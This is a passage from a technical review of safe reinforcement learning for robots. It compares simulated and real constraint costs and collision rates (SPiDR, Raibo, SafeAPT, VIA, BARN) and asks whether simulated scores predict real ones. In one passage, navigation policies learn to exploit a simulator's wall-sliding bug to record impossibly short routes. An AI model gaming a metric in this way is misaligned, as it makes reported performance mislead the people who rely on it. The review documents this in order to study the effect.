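The motor settings in the test lie well inside the range covered in training, so the new difficulty comes from the damping and, to a smaller extent, the mass. Damping is the resistance that slows the robot when its motor stops pushing. If resistance is proportional to speed, the robot coasts a distance equal to its speed times its mass divided by the damping. From the same speed, it coasts 1.05/0.6 = 1.75 times as far at the extreme setting as in training, and about 1.3 times as far with the average test values. An engineer could easily make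 an error of this size when modeling a real robot's wheels and floor.

Both nominal training and domain randomization broke the constraint under this change, but SPiDR satisfied it. This is direct evidence that a moderate error in the dynamics can make a navigation policy unsafe even if it trained on varied simulators. The paper only plots the costs, so the exact size of the violation isn't given. The scores are also hard to compare with earlier ones. As written, the paper's cost formula gives a robot a cost of 3 in a single step if it touches a vase, sets a vase moving and stands in a hazard, whereas the original Safety Gym would count 1.

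SPiDR met the limit on PointGoal2, but the target was not a near-zero cost. How much reward it gave up is also less clear than on other tasks. As and colleagues report that SPiDR was both safe and competitive with the best achievable reward on HumanoidWalk, QuadrupedRun, WalkerWalk and RaceCar, but they do not list PointGoal2.

### How much caution the shifted tasks required

In CartpoleBalance, where the robot only has to keep the pole upright, As and colleagues tried penalty weights λ from 0 to 0.95 with several ranges of motor strength. A weight of 0.6 satisfied the constraint for every range but reduced the reward somewhat. Results also depended on how many simulators SPiDR used to measure disagreement. With at least eight, the cost stayed within the limit on the three walking and running tasks.

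The team then checked whether the average penalty was larger than the rise in each policy's cost between the training and test simulators, as the theory requires. It was larger on all six tasks. On HumanoidWalk the two were almost equal, so a slightly larger change in the dynamics might have raised the cost by more than the penalty.

These checks use the test simulator to judge the penalty, which an engineer cannot do before deployment. If a team tunes λ on the second simulator, as the paper does on physical robots, the policy is selected partly on its results there, and that simulator no longer counts as unseen. For an unbiased test, the team would need a third simulator whose changes played no part in choosing λ.

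A stricter training constraint did not remove the need for the penalty. In another CartpoleBalance experiment, As and colleagues combined PPO with Sauté, which aims to keep every episode within the limit. Without the penalty, the policy still exceeded the limit in the test simulator. With a large enough penalty, it met the limit and lost little reward. A policy can respond to a shrinking cost budget only with actions whose effects it learned under the training dynamics.

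### Wrong observations instead of wrong dynamics

All of these tests change how the system responds to an action and leave the policy's observations as they were in training. A different kind of test keeps the dynamics and corrupts the observations. It can add random noise, or it can search for the most harmful errors within a small bound ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o_t+\delta_t).$$

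Here o_t is the correct observation at step *t*, δ_t is the error added to it, and the policy π chooses its action based on the sum.

Random noise is usually the milder of these tests because independent errors partly cancel. If each position reading is off by about 5 centimeters at random, the average of 25 readings is off by about 1 centimeter. Averaging does not help if a miscalibrated sensor is always 5 centimeters off in the same direction. The worst-case search can produce such a consistent error, or errors timed for when the robot is close to a hazard. It gives an upper limit on the harm from errors of size ε, but real sensors rarely fail in exactly the most harmful way.

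The diabetes simulator shows why observation errors need to be tested separately. Its glucose sensor drifts up or down by as much as 10%, adds noise and occasionally drops out. A patient with a true glucose level of 65 mg/dL can therefore have a reading of 71.5, which is high enough to bypass the simulator's rule against giving insulin below 70. But Kwon and colleagues used the same sensor model in training and testing, so their results show how policies cope with new patients, not with a different sensor, such as one that drifts by 20%.

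SPiDR's penalty measures disagreement about the next state, which is available exactly in simulation, so it does not target this kind of error. As and colleagues trained one policy on images, in a version of CartpoleSwingup where it received only three small grayscale frames at a time. The penalty still used the true positions and speeds, which were hidden from the policy. The policy met the cost limit after the dynamics changed, so the method can work with a camera. The experiment did not test a change in lighting or camera angle, and the penalty has no term that would make the policy more conservative in response to one.

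### What a shifted test could add to a near-zero score

Neither Kwon and colleagues nor As and colleagues tested SafeDreamer, and their simulated experiments did not start from policies with near-zero cost, so their results are only indirect evidence about such policies. A policy with near-zero cost can incur some extra cost after a shift and still stay within a limit of 25, but its cost may no longer be near zero.

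SafeDreamer may also be especially sensitive to new dynamics because its actor practiced on rollouts from a world model of one simulator. If a real robot coasts 1.75 times as far, the agent can still see the hazard getting closer and react, but its actor learned when to brake from the shorter coasting distance. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a related weakness in Dyna-Q, a simple algorithm that also learns using a model. If an obstacle moves slightly, Dyna-Q needs many training steps to update its model and often follows a poor route until then, while a frozen agent would not update its model at all.

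A laboratory could measure this sensitivity by testing a trained SafeDreamer policy while lowering the damping from 100% to 60% in ten stages, with 3,000 episodes at each stage. If no violations occurred at a stage, that would be enough episodes to support a claim of fewer than one violation in 1,000 episodes. The whole test would take 30 million simulator steps, about 6% of what Tomilin and colleagues used to train a single agent, although rendering camera images makes each step slower.

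The result would be a curve of cost against model error, which is much more useful to an engineer than a single score. If the cost stayed near zero down to 80% damping and then rose steeply, the engineer would know that the simulator's damping must be accurate to within about 20%, and could measure the real robot to check. Combinations of errors would need separate tests, since a robot may cope with low damping or a heavy load but not both.

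### The second simulator is also a model

A sim-to-sim test can only include differences that somebody has programmed. The training and test patients in the diabetes study have different parameters but the same equations. They also follow every recommendation that the simulator accepts, whereas real patients forget doses and leave meals unfinished. A policy that scored equally well on all 30 virtual patients could therefore still fail with a real one. The RaceCar simulators differ more deeply, but both are bicycle models, which represent each pair of wheels as a single wheel on a flat surface, so neither can represent the car tipping over in a sharp turn. In each of these tests, both simulators also use the same cost function, so any harm it omits goes uncounted in both.

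Because of these limits, failures are more informative than successes. If a policy trained with domain randomization breaks a constraint because damping has fallen by up to 40%, it cannot be trusted on a real robot whose damping could plausibly be that far off, even if the second simulator is wrong in other respects. SPiDR's success on RaceCar shows that its policy can cope with the tire forces in one model. It is little evidence that the policy can cope with a worn tire, a wet floor or a steering delay, unless those affect the car in a similar way.

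## Trials of constrained policies on physical robots

A physical robot exposes a policy to effects that both simulators in a sim-to-sim test may leave out, such as worn tires, motor delays and uneven ground. The most direct evidence comes from training a policy under a cost constraint in simulation and then measuring the same cost on the robot.

### SPiDR on a race car and a quadruped

SPiDR, a method from As and colleagues, penalizes actions whose results differ across its randomized simulators. The team tested it on a small remote-controlled race car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained every policy entirely in simulation, then evaluated each one in five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

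The car had to reach a fixed target while avoiding three obstacles. As in the simulated RaceCar task, each step in contact with an obstacle incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, and each step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1. The cost limit must have been above 7.5, because the team also tried 7.5 as a stricter limit. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and each step incurred a cost of 1 if any joint entered the outermost quarter of its range. Moving a joint that far can make the legs hit each other, which may cause a fall or damage the robot. The team chose this cost because the Go1 measures its joint angles reliably. The paper plots the measured costs for both machines but doesn't list the values.

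Plain domain randomization met the constraint in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real robots, the car and the Go1, while SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. SPiDR's caution did not reduce its reward much. On the car, it earned more than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to reality.

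The robust method RAMU, trained with its default settings, followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed all its trials without falling. RAMU trains in a single nominal simulator, and As and colleagues think the lack of randomization explains most of its failures. They suggest that combining the two approaches might work better, so the result is only weak evidence against RAMU's treatment of risk. Falls are also a different measure from the joint-angle cost.

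The Go1 result held with two learning algorithms. The team first used SAC, which reuses stored experience, and then repeated the experiments with PPO. Both times, SPiDR met the constraint on the real robot, while domain randomization met it only in simulation.

A simpler remedy is to train with a stricter limit and hope that the margin covers the simulator's errors. As and colleagues tried this on the car with training limits of 7.5 and 0. The stricter limits reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the original limit. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraint even in simulation, the same difficulty that earlier methods had in Safety Gym. Setting the training limit to zero therefore isn't enough, but the experiment leaves open how a policy that had actually reached zero cost in simulation would have performed on the car.

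### What five or ten trials can support

All the car's trials started from roughly the same position, with the target and obstacles in fixed places. A motion-capture system measured the car's position and orientation. The trials therefore tested whether the policy could handle the car's real dynamics, but not whether it could handle new layouts or obstacles that a camera fails to detect.

A few trials can show that an average is below a limit if the results are consistent and the gap is large, but they are much less informative about rare crashes. If the car crashed at speed in 10% of trials, there would be a 59% chance of seeing no crash in five trials, even though one crash could add more cost than several good trials combined.

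The Go1 experiment probably ran more than ten trials per method, because a success rate of 12% is impossible with ten. The team trained five networks per setting, so the figure presumably combines 50 trials, ten per network. If SPiDR also completed 50 trials without a fall, its average fall rate is at most 5.8% under the zero-failure bound, but the limit for any single network is still 26%.

The team also tuned SPiDR's penalty weight λ partly on the real robots. They compared weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65 on the car, and found that with a weight of 45 it met the constraint and still reached the target. With so few trials, a weight can look safe by chance, so separate trials run after choosing the weight would give a fairer estimate of the final policy's cost.

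The trials give stronger evidence that domain randomization fails than that SPiDR is safe. Domain randomization exceeded the limit by a large margin on two very different machines, and with two learning algorithms on one of them, which would be hard to explain by bad luck. This is good evidence that meeting a constraint in simulation does not guarantee meeting it on a real robot. SPiDR is a promising way to reduce the problem, but the trials can't establish that it makes dangerous events rare.

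### Twenty-five minutes of walking outdoors

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies for seven simulated robots under 11 constraints, then ran the policies on two physical quadrupeds, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, without further training. The physical robots crossed stairs, loose planks, slippery slopes and piles of leaves.

The team then recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo on a hiking route and a campus route. They checked the three constraints that the robot's sensors measure directly. Each cost is roughly the share of time steps in which a joint leaves its permitted range:

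| Constraint | Simulated cost | Real cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| Joint velocity | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Joint torque | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

The real robot met all three limits, and two of the costs were lower than in simulation. But at 100 decisions per second, 25 minutes contain about 150,000 steps, so a cost of 0.007 corresponds to about 1,050 steps with a joint outside its preferred range. This may be acceptable for a joint that still has room to move, but the same rate would be alarming if each event were a collision with a person.

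The policies may have transferred successfully partly because they stayed well below their cost limits in training. The algorithm uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the cost approaches its limit. Raibo's simulated joint-angle cost could have risen by two thirds before reaching the limit of 0.025. The policy trained with P3O, which stops penalizing cost once a policy meets the limit, finished training at exactly 0.025.

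The simulated and real costs probably come from different networks. The team first trained a "teacher" with information available only in simulation, then trained a "student" to copy the teacher using sensor data. The student ran on the robot, while the simulated costs appear to be the teacher's. The terrain was different too, so the drop from 0.015 in simulation to 0.007 on the robot does not show that the same policy was safer in reality.

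Eight constraints had no measurements from the real robot. One of them limits contact between the robot's body and the ground or its own legs, which is probably closer to physical harm than an unusual joint angle. According to As and colleagues, research combining constraints with domain randomization for walking robots has mostly used constraints to shape the gait and checked them in simulation. Kim and colleagues' recording is a partial exception. *CaT* (2024) fits the description better, because it reports how well policies satisfied torque constraints on flat ground in simulation but describes a real robot's parkour run by the obstacles it overcame.

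### Using real trials to correct the safety estimate

In *SafeAPT*, Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) let a robot learn from its physical trials. The robot, a Kuka arm, had to hit an ice hockey puck across a whiteboard so that the puck stopped at a target. The target was 10 centimeters from a safety boundary marked by a row of wooden cubes, so a shot slightly too hard could break the constraint.

The method has three stages:

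1. In simulation, it builds a large collection of shots that send the puck to different places. It tests each shot under several friction values and records the lowest safety score, which is the puck's smallest distance from the edge.
2. On the real robot, two statistical models predict the reward and safety of every shot. They start from the simulated results and correct them after each real one.
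3. The robot considers only shots whose predicted safety, minus a margin for uncertainty, meets the limit. Among these it tries the one that promises the largest improvement in reward.

The researchers repeated the experiment eight times with 15 shots each, and none of the 120 shots violated the safety limit. They also tested versions with a component removed, and constrained Bayesian optimization (CBO), which searches directly for a good shot without the simulated collection. The table converts their counts into violations per 100 shots.

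| Method | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.35 | 0 |
| SafeAPT trained with one friction value | 3.7 | 20 |
| CBO | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| SafeAPT without the learned safety model | 79 | 29 |

The version without a learned safety model relied only on the simulated safety scores and violated the limit in 29% of real shots, even though each score was the worst case over several friction values. The method therefore needed real data to succeed.

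Simulated violation rates also predicted the real ones poorly. Training with one friction value looked safer than CBO in simulation, but on the real robot it violated the limit about four times as often. The simulated tests did not exactly match the physical task, so some difference is unsurprising.

SafeAPT uses the result of each real shot to choose the next, so its 120 clean shots show that a small amount of real feedback can keep a search safe when a mistake only sends a puck too far. They do not show that a policy can be safe without any real data. For a car near pedestrians, collecting even the first few corrections could be too dangerous.

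### Collisions in navigation trials

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of real trials covered here. Its method, VIA, limits the average cost over the worst 10% of episodes. Each step within half a meter of an obstacle adds 1 to the cost, and coming within 40 centimeters counts as a collision and ends the episode. In simulation, VIA's average cost was 1.52 over episodes of up to 300 steps, which is low but not near zero.

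The team then ran the policy 500 times on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot, in a laboratory that matched the simulated layout. The collision rate rose from 1.7% in simulation to 8.0% on the robot, or about 40 collisions. If the trials were independent, the real rate probably lies between 6% and 11%. The simulated rate is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points across training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The training simulation used a different robot, a TurtleBot3, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison does not include the cost return on the real robot.

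He, Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the transfer as successful, partly because a second measure, the safety rate, barely changed (99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on the robot). To calculate it, they find the range of actions the policy could choose in each state the robot visited if its observations were slightly wrong. They then simulate a sample of those actions for one control interval and count the state as safe if none leads to a collision.

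The safety rate can stay just as high while collisions become much more common, because most states in an episode are far from an obstacle. Even in the real episodes that ended in a collision, 91.0% of states counted as safe. The collision rate is therefore the better measure of whether safety carried over from simulation to the real robot.

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, tested a four-legged robot that navigated by camera without depth measurements. They trained it first in a basic simulator and then in a more realistic one, which they called the Lab. The robot had one policy for reaching the goal and a backup policy for avoiding obstacles. A safety critic, a network that estimates how close the robot is to danger, triggered the switch to the backup.

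Hsu and colleagues ran their robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces. They report that their critic, which learns from near misses as well as collisions, led to significantly fewer violations in real deployment than critics trained on a yes-or-no safety signal. They also calculated lower bounds of 70–90% on expected performance and safety in new environments. Such bounds generally assume that the new environments come from the same distribution as those used to calculate them, and a 90% bound still allows one failure in ten.

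*SEA-Nav* (2026) tested a navigating quadruped in 300 simulated trials at each of three difficulty levels, but in only ten physical trials per environment. The simulated tests counted a collision even if the robot later reached its goal. This is good practice for physical trials, because a robot can hit someone and still complete its task.

### The trials side by side

| Study and machine | Real trials | Simulated result | Real result | Protections present |
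|---|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues, race car | 5 per policy | Cost within limit | SPiDR within limit; domain randomization above it | Small car, bounded arena, motion capture |
| As and colleagues, Go1 | 10 per policy | Cost within limit | SPiDR within limit; domain randomization above it | Cost starts before the joints reach their mechanical limits |
| Kim and colleagues, Raibo | About 25 minutes | Costs of 0.015, 0.004 and 0.001 | Costs of 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002 | None described with the results |
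| Kaushik and colleagues, Kuka arm | 120 shots | 0.35 violations per 100 shots | No violations | Safety model screens each shot; cubes mark the boundary |
| He, Huang and colleagues, Jackal | 500 | Average cost 1.52; 1.7% collisions | 8.0% collisions; cost not listed | Controlled laboratory |
| Hsu and colleagues, quadruped | 30 | Lower bounds of 70–90% on performance and safety | Fewer violations than with two other safety critics | Backup policy takes over near obstacles |

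The table cannot be used to rank the methods because its rows measure different things. A joint outside its preferred range, a puck near the edge and a collision with an obstacle differ greatly in severity.

In Hsu and colleagues' trials, the backup policy was part of the system, so a safe run is evidence about both policies together. A person with a stop button could also keep a run safe without appearing in the results, because stopping a robot just before an impact keeps the recorded cost at zero. The results for SPiDR, Raibo and the Jackal do not include counts of such interventions, which would make the trials much easier to interpret.

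### Whether publication favors successful transfers

Publication probably favors successful results, although none of these studies measures the effect. In each study, the researchers judged that their own method transferred successfully, and most of the clear failures occurred with comparison methods or weakened versions. VIA is a useful exception because the researchers published the increase in collisions, even though they called the transfer successful.

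Selective publication is more misleading when each study runs only a few trials. Suppose that 20 laboratories each test a policy that has a 20% chance of violating its safety limit in each trial. If each laboratory runs five trials, about seven of them will see no violations. If only those seven publish, readers will see seven perfect transfers from simulation, even though the true violation rate is 20%.

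Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the alternatives, which can make the alternatives look worse. As and colleagues adjusted SPiDR's penalty on the real machines but ran RAMU with its default settings. This makes the size of SPiDR's advantage over RAMU less certain, but it doesn't explain the failure of domain randomization, which has no penalty weight to adjust.

Independent repeats would help, especially if the team running them fixed the policy, the number of trials and the cost limit beforehand. For the Go1, As and colleagues have made repeats easier by releasing their trained policies and 75 videos of the trials. Another laboratory with the same robot could run those policies for hundreds of episodes, on different floors and after months of wear, and publish every result.

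## Whether simulated navigation scores predict real ones

Most physical trials of constrained policies tested only a few methods on each robot, too few to show whether methods that score better in simulation are generally safer on a real robot. An engineer who chooses a method from a benchmark table assumes that they are. Testing that assumption requires running several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, then comparing the scores.

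### Safety Gym tasks on real wheeled robots

Near-zero costs are reported on the Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium benchmarks, but nobody seems to have trained policies on their standard tasks, run them on a real wheeled robot and published both the simulated and real costs. One likely reason is that the benchmarks' Point robot is a simplified shape with no commercial counterpart, so a team would first have to rebuild the task around a real machine.

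A few teams have trained policies in a simulator of the Jackal robot and run them on the real one. *TRC* (2023) and its successor, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), did this without further training. The later experiment used Safety Gym's reward and cost functions and eight randomly placed obstacles. On the real robot, coming within 20 centimeters of an obstacle counted as a failure. This setup is well suited to comparing simulated and real cost, but it doesn't test Safety Gym's own robots.

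*Safe CoR* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator for a method that learns from two sets of demonstrations, one pursuing reward and the other safety. The paper reports that adding this method to existing algorithms reduced constraint violations on the real Jackal by 88%. This figure compares methods on the real robot, so it doesn't show how close the simulated cost was to the real cost.

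Their experiments provide weak evidence that the ranking of methods changes with the machine. On Safety Gym's goal task, a version of WCSAC, a Lagrangian algorithm, had the fewest violations, at 0.21 per episode. PPO-Lagrangian had the lowest cost return, 14.6, but earned very little reward. The team left both algorithms out of the main Jackal experiments because they had performed poorly in the Jackal simulator and on the robot. The evidence is weak because "poorly" may refer to reward as much as safety.

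*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) starts closer to near-zero cost, with a cost limit of 0 on Safety Gym's simulated push tasks. The researchers then transferred the policy to a real task of pushing a box around obstacles. This shows that such a policy can run on hardware, but not whether its simulated cost predicts its real cost.

Papers that keep the benchmark's own tasks tend to use "sim-to-real" to mean transfer from one simulator to another. This is how As and colleagues tested PointGoal2. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) follows their protocol with three sizes of change. Tangri and Calliess tested SafetyPointGoal1 in a "production" environment that is also simulated.

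### Nine policies in a room and its simulated copy

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, directly measured how well simulated scores predict real ones in robot navigation without cost constraints. They set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 meter room, scanned it with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator. They then ran the same policies in the room and in its simulated copy. The task was for a small wheeled robot, the LoCoBot, to reach a point given by its distance and direction.

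The team trained nine policies in other simulated buildings. The policies differed in their sensors (a color camera, a depth camera, or depth estimated from color) and in the settings of the training simulator. Each policy attempted five routes through each of three obstacle arrangements, three times in the real world and three times in simulation, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about 40 hours.

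To summarize the results, Kadian and colleagues proposed the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). Let s_i be the average score of policy *i* in simulation and r_i its score on the robot. The SRCC is the ordinary Pearson correlation between them:

$$\mathrm{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, while a value near 0 means simulated scores barely help predict real ones.

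With the settings of a 2019 simulation contest, the SRCC for success rate was only 0.18. The simulated task was too easy to separate good policies from bad ones, since nearly all of them succeeded in almost every simulated run while their real success rates varied widely. A second measure, which also rewards short routes, gave an SRCC of 0.603, but the simulator still ranked nine of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order. Near-zero cost creates the same problem, because a benchmark cannot rank methods that all score close to 0.

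Part of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the surface instead of stopping. Habitat then measured the distance traveled as a straight line between the start and end of the slide, even if that line passed through the wall. Policies learned to exploit this and recorded routes shorter than the shortest possible route. This doesn't work on the real LoCoBot, because a bump sensor stops the robot on contact.

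The researchers then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest SRCC, switching sliding on or off and varying the random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route measure, and reduced the number of misordered pairs to five. The route scores also moved closer to the real ones. Based on the scores Kadian and colleagues list, their average error fell from 0.14 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

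The improvement may be smaller with other policies or rooms, because the team chose the simulator settings using the same nine policies and the same room on which it then reported the correlation. The estimate is also imprecise. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.844 from nine policies has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97, even before allowing for the search over settings. The best settings included no movement error, which is odd because real robots never move perfectly. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of this error may not have matched real conditions. The sliding result is more convincing because it has a clear physical explanation.

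### A perfect ranking with the wrong rate

The SRCC measures whether simulated and real scores rise together, which is different from whether they are equal. Suppose that four invented policies have these collision rates:

| Policy | Collisions per 100 simulated runs | Collisions per 100 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 |
| C | 0.3 | 6 |
| D | 0.4 | 8 |

The simulator ranks the policies perfectly, so the SRCC is 1, but every real rate is 20 times the simulated one. If the operator accepts at most one collision in 100 runs, all four policies pass in simulation and fail in reality. A robot that completes 200 runs a day with policy A would have four collisions a day, whereas the simulation predicts one every five days.

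A simulator can also rank policies wrongly while predicting their rates closely. If two policies have real rates of 0.50% and 0.52% and the simulator swaps them, either choice is still about as safe as predicted.

A researcher choosing which algorithm to develop further needs only a correct ranking. Deciding whether to deploy a robot requires the absolute rate at which it hits people, because the best of four policies may still be too dangerous to use.

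The real collision rate is especially hard to infer when the simulated rate is near zero, even if the SRCC is 1. The SRCC would be 1 if every policy collided 20 times as often in reality as in simulation, and a policy with no simulated collisions would then have no real ones. It would also be 1 if real conditions added five collisions per 100 runs to every policy, for example because the sensor misses glass doors, and the same policy would then have a real rate of 5%.

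### Searching for objects in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet et al., 2022) tested three approaches on a robot that had to find common objects, such as a chair or a toilet, in homes it had never seen. The end-to-end approach used one neural network to turn camera images into movements. The modular approach built a map of the objects it recognized, used a learned policy to choose where to look next, and used a conventional planner to get there. The classical approach used the same map and planner but always headed for the nearest unexplored area.

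Each approach made 60 attempts across six real homes. The simulated scores came from 1,093 attempts in 20 scanned homes.

| Approach | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The simulator ranked the three approaches correctly, but its 77% success rate for the end-to-end approach was far too high. That figure also seems to come from a different version of the policy than the one tested in the six homes. Gervet and colleagues had compared four versions in a single home and selected the one that did best there, which had scored 48% in the simulated benchmark. For the same version, the drop would therefore be from 48% to 23%, which is still large.

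The comparison of those four versions shows that the ranking can fail as well:

| End-to-end version | Simulated success | Successes in ten real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's camera settings, image labeling trained in simulation | 77% | 0 |
| Robot's camera settings, image labeling trained in simulation | 71% | 0 |
| Robot's camera settings, image labeling trained on real photographs | 61% | 1 |
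| As above, without reinforcement learning | 48% | 3 |

The better a version did in simulation, the worse it tended to do in the home. Applying Kadian and colleagues' formula to these numbers gives an SRCC of about −0.97. With ten attempts each, the difference between one success and three could easily be chance, so the exact value means little. But the explanation is plausible, because each change that raised the simulated score also fitted the policy more closely to the simulator. (Gervet and colleagues use the name SRCC for something else, the correlation between one policy's simulated and real outcomes on the same episodes. That correlation is undefined when every real attempt fails, as happened with two of these versions, so the values they report for them are hard to interpret.)

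Differences between simulated and real images caused much of the loss. A network trained to label objects in simulated images had an accuracy score of 0.45 on simulated images but only 0.10 on real ones. The modular policy received only a map of the labeled objects, which looks much the same in simulation and reality. SafeDreamer's camera-based policy also learned from simulated images, so it may be vulnerable to the same problem.

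Even the modular policy, which scored about the same in simulation and reality, failed for different reasons in each. Five of its six real failures involved depth sensor errors, such as those caused by reflections in mirrors and televisions, whereas the simulated sensor was perfect. More than half of its simulated failures came from mislabeled objects, which caused none of the real ones. The simulated success rate was about right partly because errors that occur only in simulation offset errors that occur only in reality, which an engineer could not rely on in a building with more mirrors.

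### The BARN Challenge

The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge is an annual contest that tests complete navigation systems in simulation and then on a real Jackal robot. The organizers' report on the first edition, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022), called driving through tight spaces "far from being a solved problem". By 2024, several teams had come so close to the maximum simulated score that the organizers raised it from 0.25 to 0.5 to reward faster driving.

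Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, report the fifth edition, held in Vienna in June 2026. Each team's software drove the simulated robot ten times through each of 50 unseen obstacle courses. The score for one run is

$$s = \mathbb{1}[\text{success}] \times \frac{T^*}{\mathrm{clip}(T,\,2T^*,\,8T^*)},$$

where T is the time taken and T* is the time the shortest path would take at top speed. The clip function raises times below 2T* to 2T* and lowers times above 8T* to 8T*. Any collision, or failure to reach the goal, scores 0. Because a successful run can earn at most 0.5, an average of 0.4975 is only possible if at least 99.5% of the runs succeeded.

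Four teams competed in the final, on three courses built from cardboard boxes. On each course, each team made one "cold" attempt without adjusting its software, then five timed attempts, of which the best three counted.

| Team | Simulated score | Lowest possible simulated success rate | Official real result | Successes in all attempts listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 99.5% | 7 of 9 | 7 of 18 |
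| EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 97.6% | 5 of 9 | 7 of 18 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 96.3% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 18 |
| Team Robo | 0.4515 | 90.3% | 3 of 9 | 3 of 18 |

The simulated and real rankings differed only in the order of the last two teams, but the success rates were very different. The team that won in simulation failed in at most two of its 500 simulated runs but succeeded in only seven of the 18 real attempts listed. There was one success in the 12 cold attempts, which most resemble deploying software straight from a simulator.

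Several things besides simulator error widened the gap. The organizers made the real courses harder than in earlier years, leaving a few centimeters of clearance around the robot. Wireless interference from a nearby robot race kept EW-Glab from connecting to its robot for most of its session on the third course, where it recorded no successes. A listed failure therefore doesn't always mean a collision. None of the finalists used machine learning, so the contest isn't direct evidence about constrained reinforcement learning. It does show that software can have a simulated success rate above 99% and still fail often in reality, even without a learned policy that could overfit the simulator.

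The 2025 BARN Challenge gives less information about the link between simulated and real scores. According to the organizers' page, nine teams entered the simulated round, and four of the eight invited teams attended the final. FSMT had the best simulated score but was not among the three winners, though it may not have attended.

### Later measurements of the link

Later studies found high correlations when the simulator copied the real test closely. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared image-processing networks on tasks that included opening a drawer and navigating to the place shown in a picture. Scores on a general-purpose simulated benchmark had an SRCC of −0.475 with real performance, compared with 0.895 for simulations built to match the real experiments. Safety Gym is closer to the general-purpose benchmark because its tasks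 do not copy any particular room or robot. Its rankings therefore need checking before anyone relies on them for a specific machine.

The strongest recent results come from robot arms. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with 752 real attempts and found a correlation of 0.96. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, with simulated success rates close to the real ones. This second finding is more useful for safety because it concerns the rates themselves. But an error of five percentage points, which is minor for a success rate of 60%, is 50 times the size of a 0.1% collision rate.

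Researchers have also questioned whether correlation is the right measure even for rankings. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that correlation becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines an alternative, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across policies. For the official BARN results, the value is 0 for each of the top two teams and 0.33 for each of the two that swapped places, an average of 0.17. This measure penalizes serious ranking mistakes more than trivial ones, but it would still be 0 for the four invented policies whose real collision rates were 20 times too high.

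### Measuring collisions instead of success

Success rates can leave out events that matter for safety, such as collisions. A run could count as a success after up to 40 collisions in Kadian and colleagues' experiment, and after up to 20 in Gervet and colleagues' experiment.

*NeuronsGym* (2023), a platform for comparing simulated and real navigation, points out that the number of collisions is also a poor guide to safety, because a robot scraping along a wall stays in contact for many steps. In *CostNav* (2025), an operator stopped a sidewalk delivery robot before it could hit anything, and the researchers estimated how hard it would have hit. They put the upper bound on the impulse at 100 newton-seconds for a 50-kilogram robot moving at one meter per second.

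Cost return is an unreliable substitute for the collision rate, even within one simulator. He, Huang and colleagues also compared VIA with other methods in the simulator. VIA had an average cost of 1.52 and collided in 1.7% of episodes. WCSAC had a similar cost, 1.79, but collided in 12%. RCPO had the lowest cost, 1.17, and a collision rate of 4%. The results varied a lot between training runs, but the mismatch also arises because a collision ends the episode, so a robot that drives straight into an obstacle incurs only a few units of cost.

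A policy can also do well in simulation and still collide often in reality. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) tested the three best training runs of PPO-Lagrangian on a small wheeled robot. Without an added safety filter, the collision rate averaged 24.9%, though over only ten trajectories.

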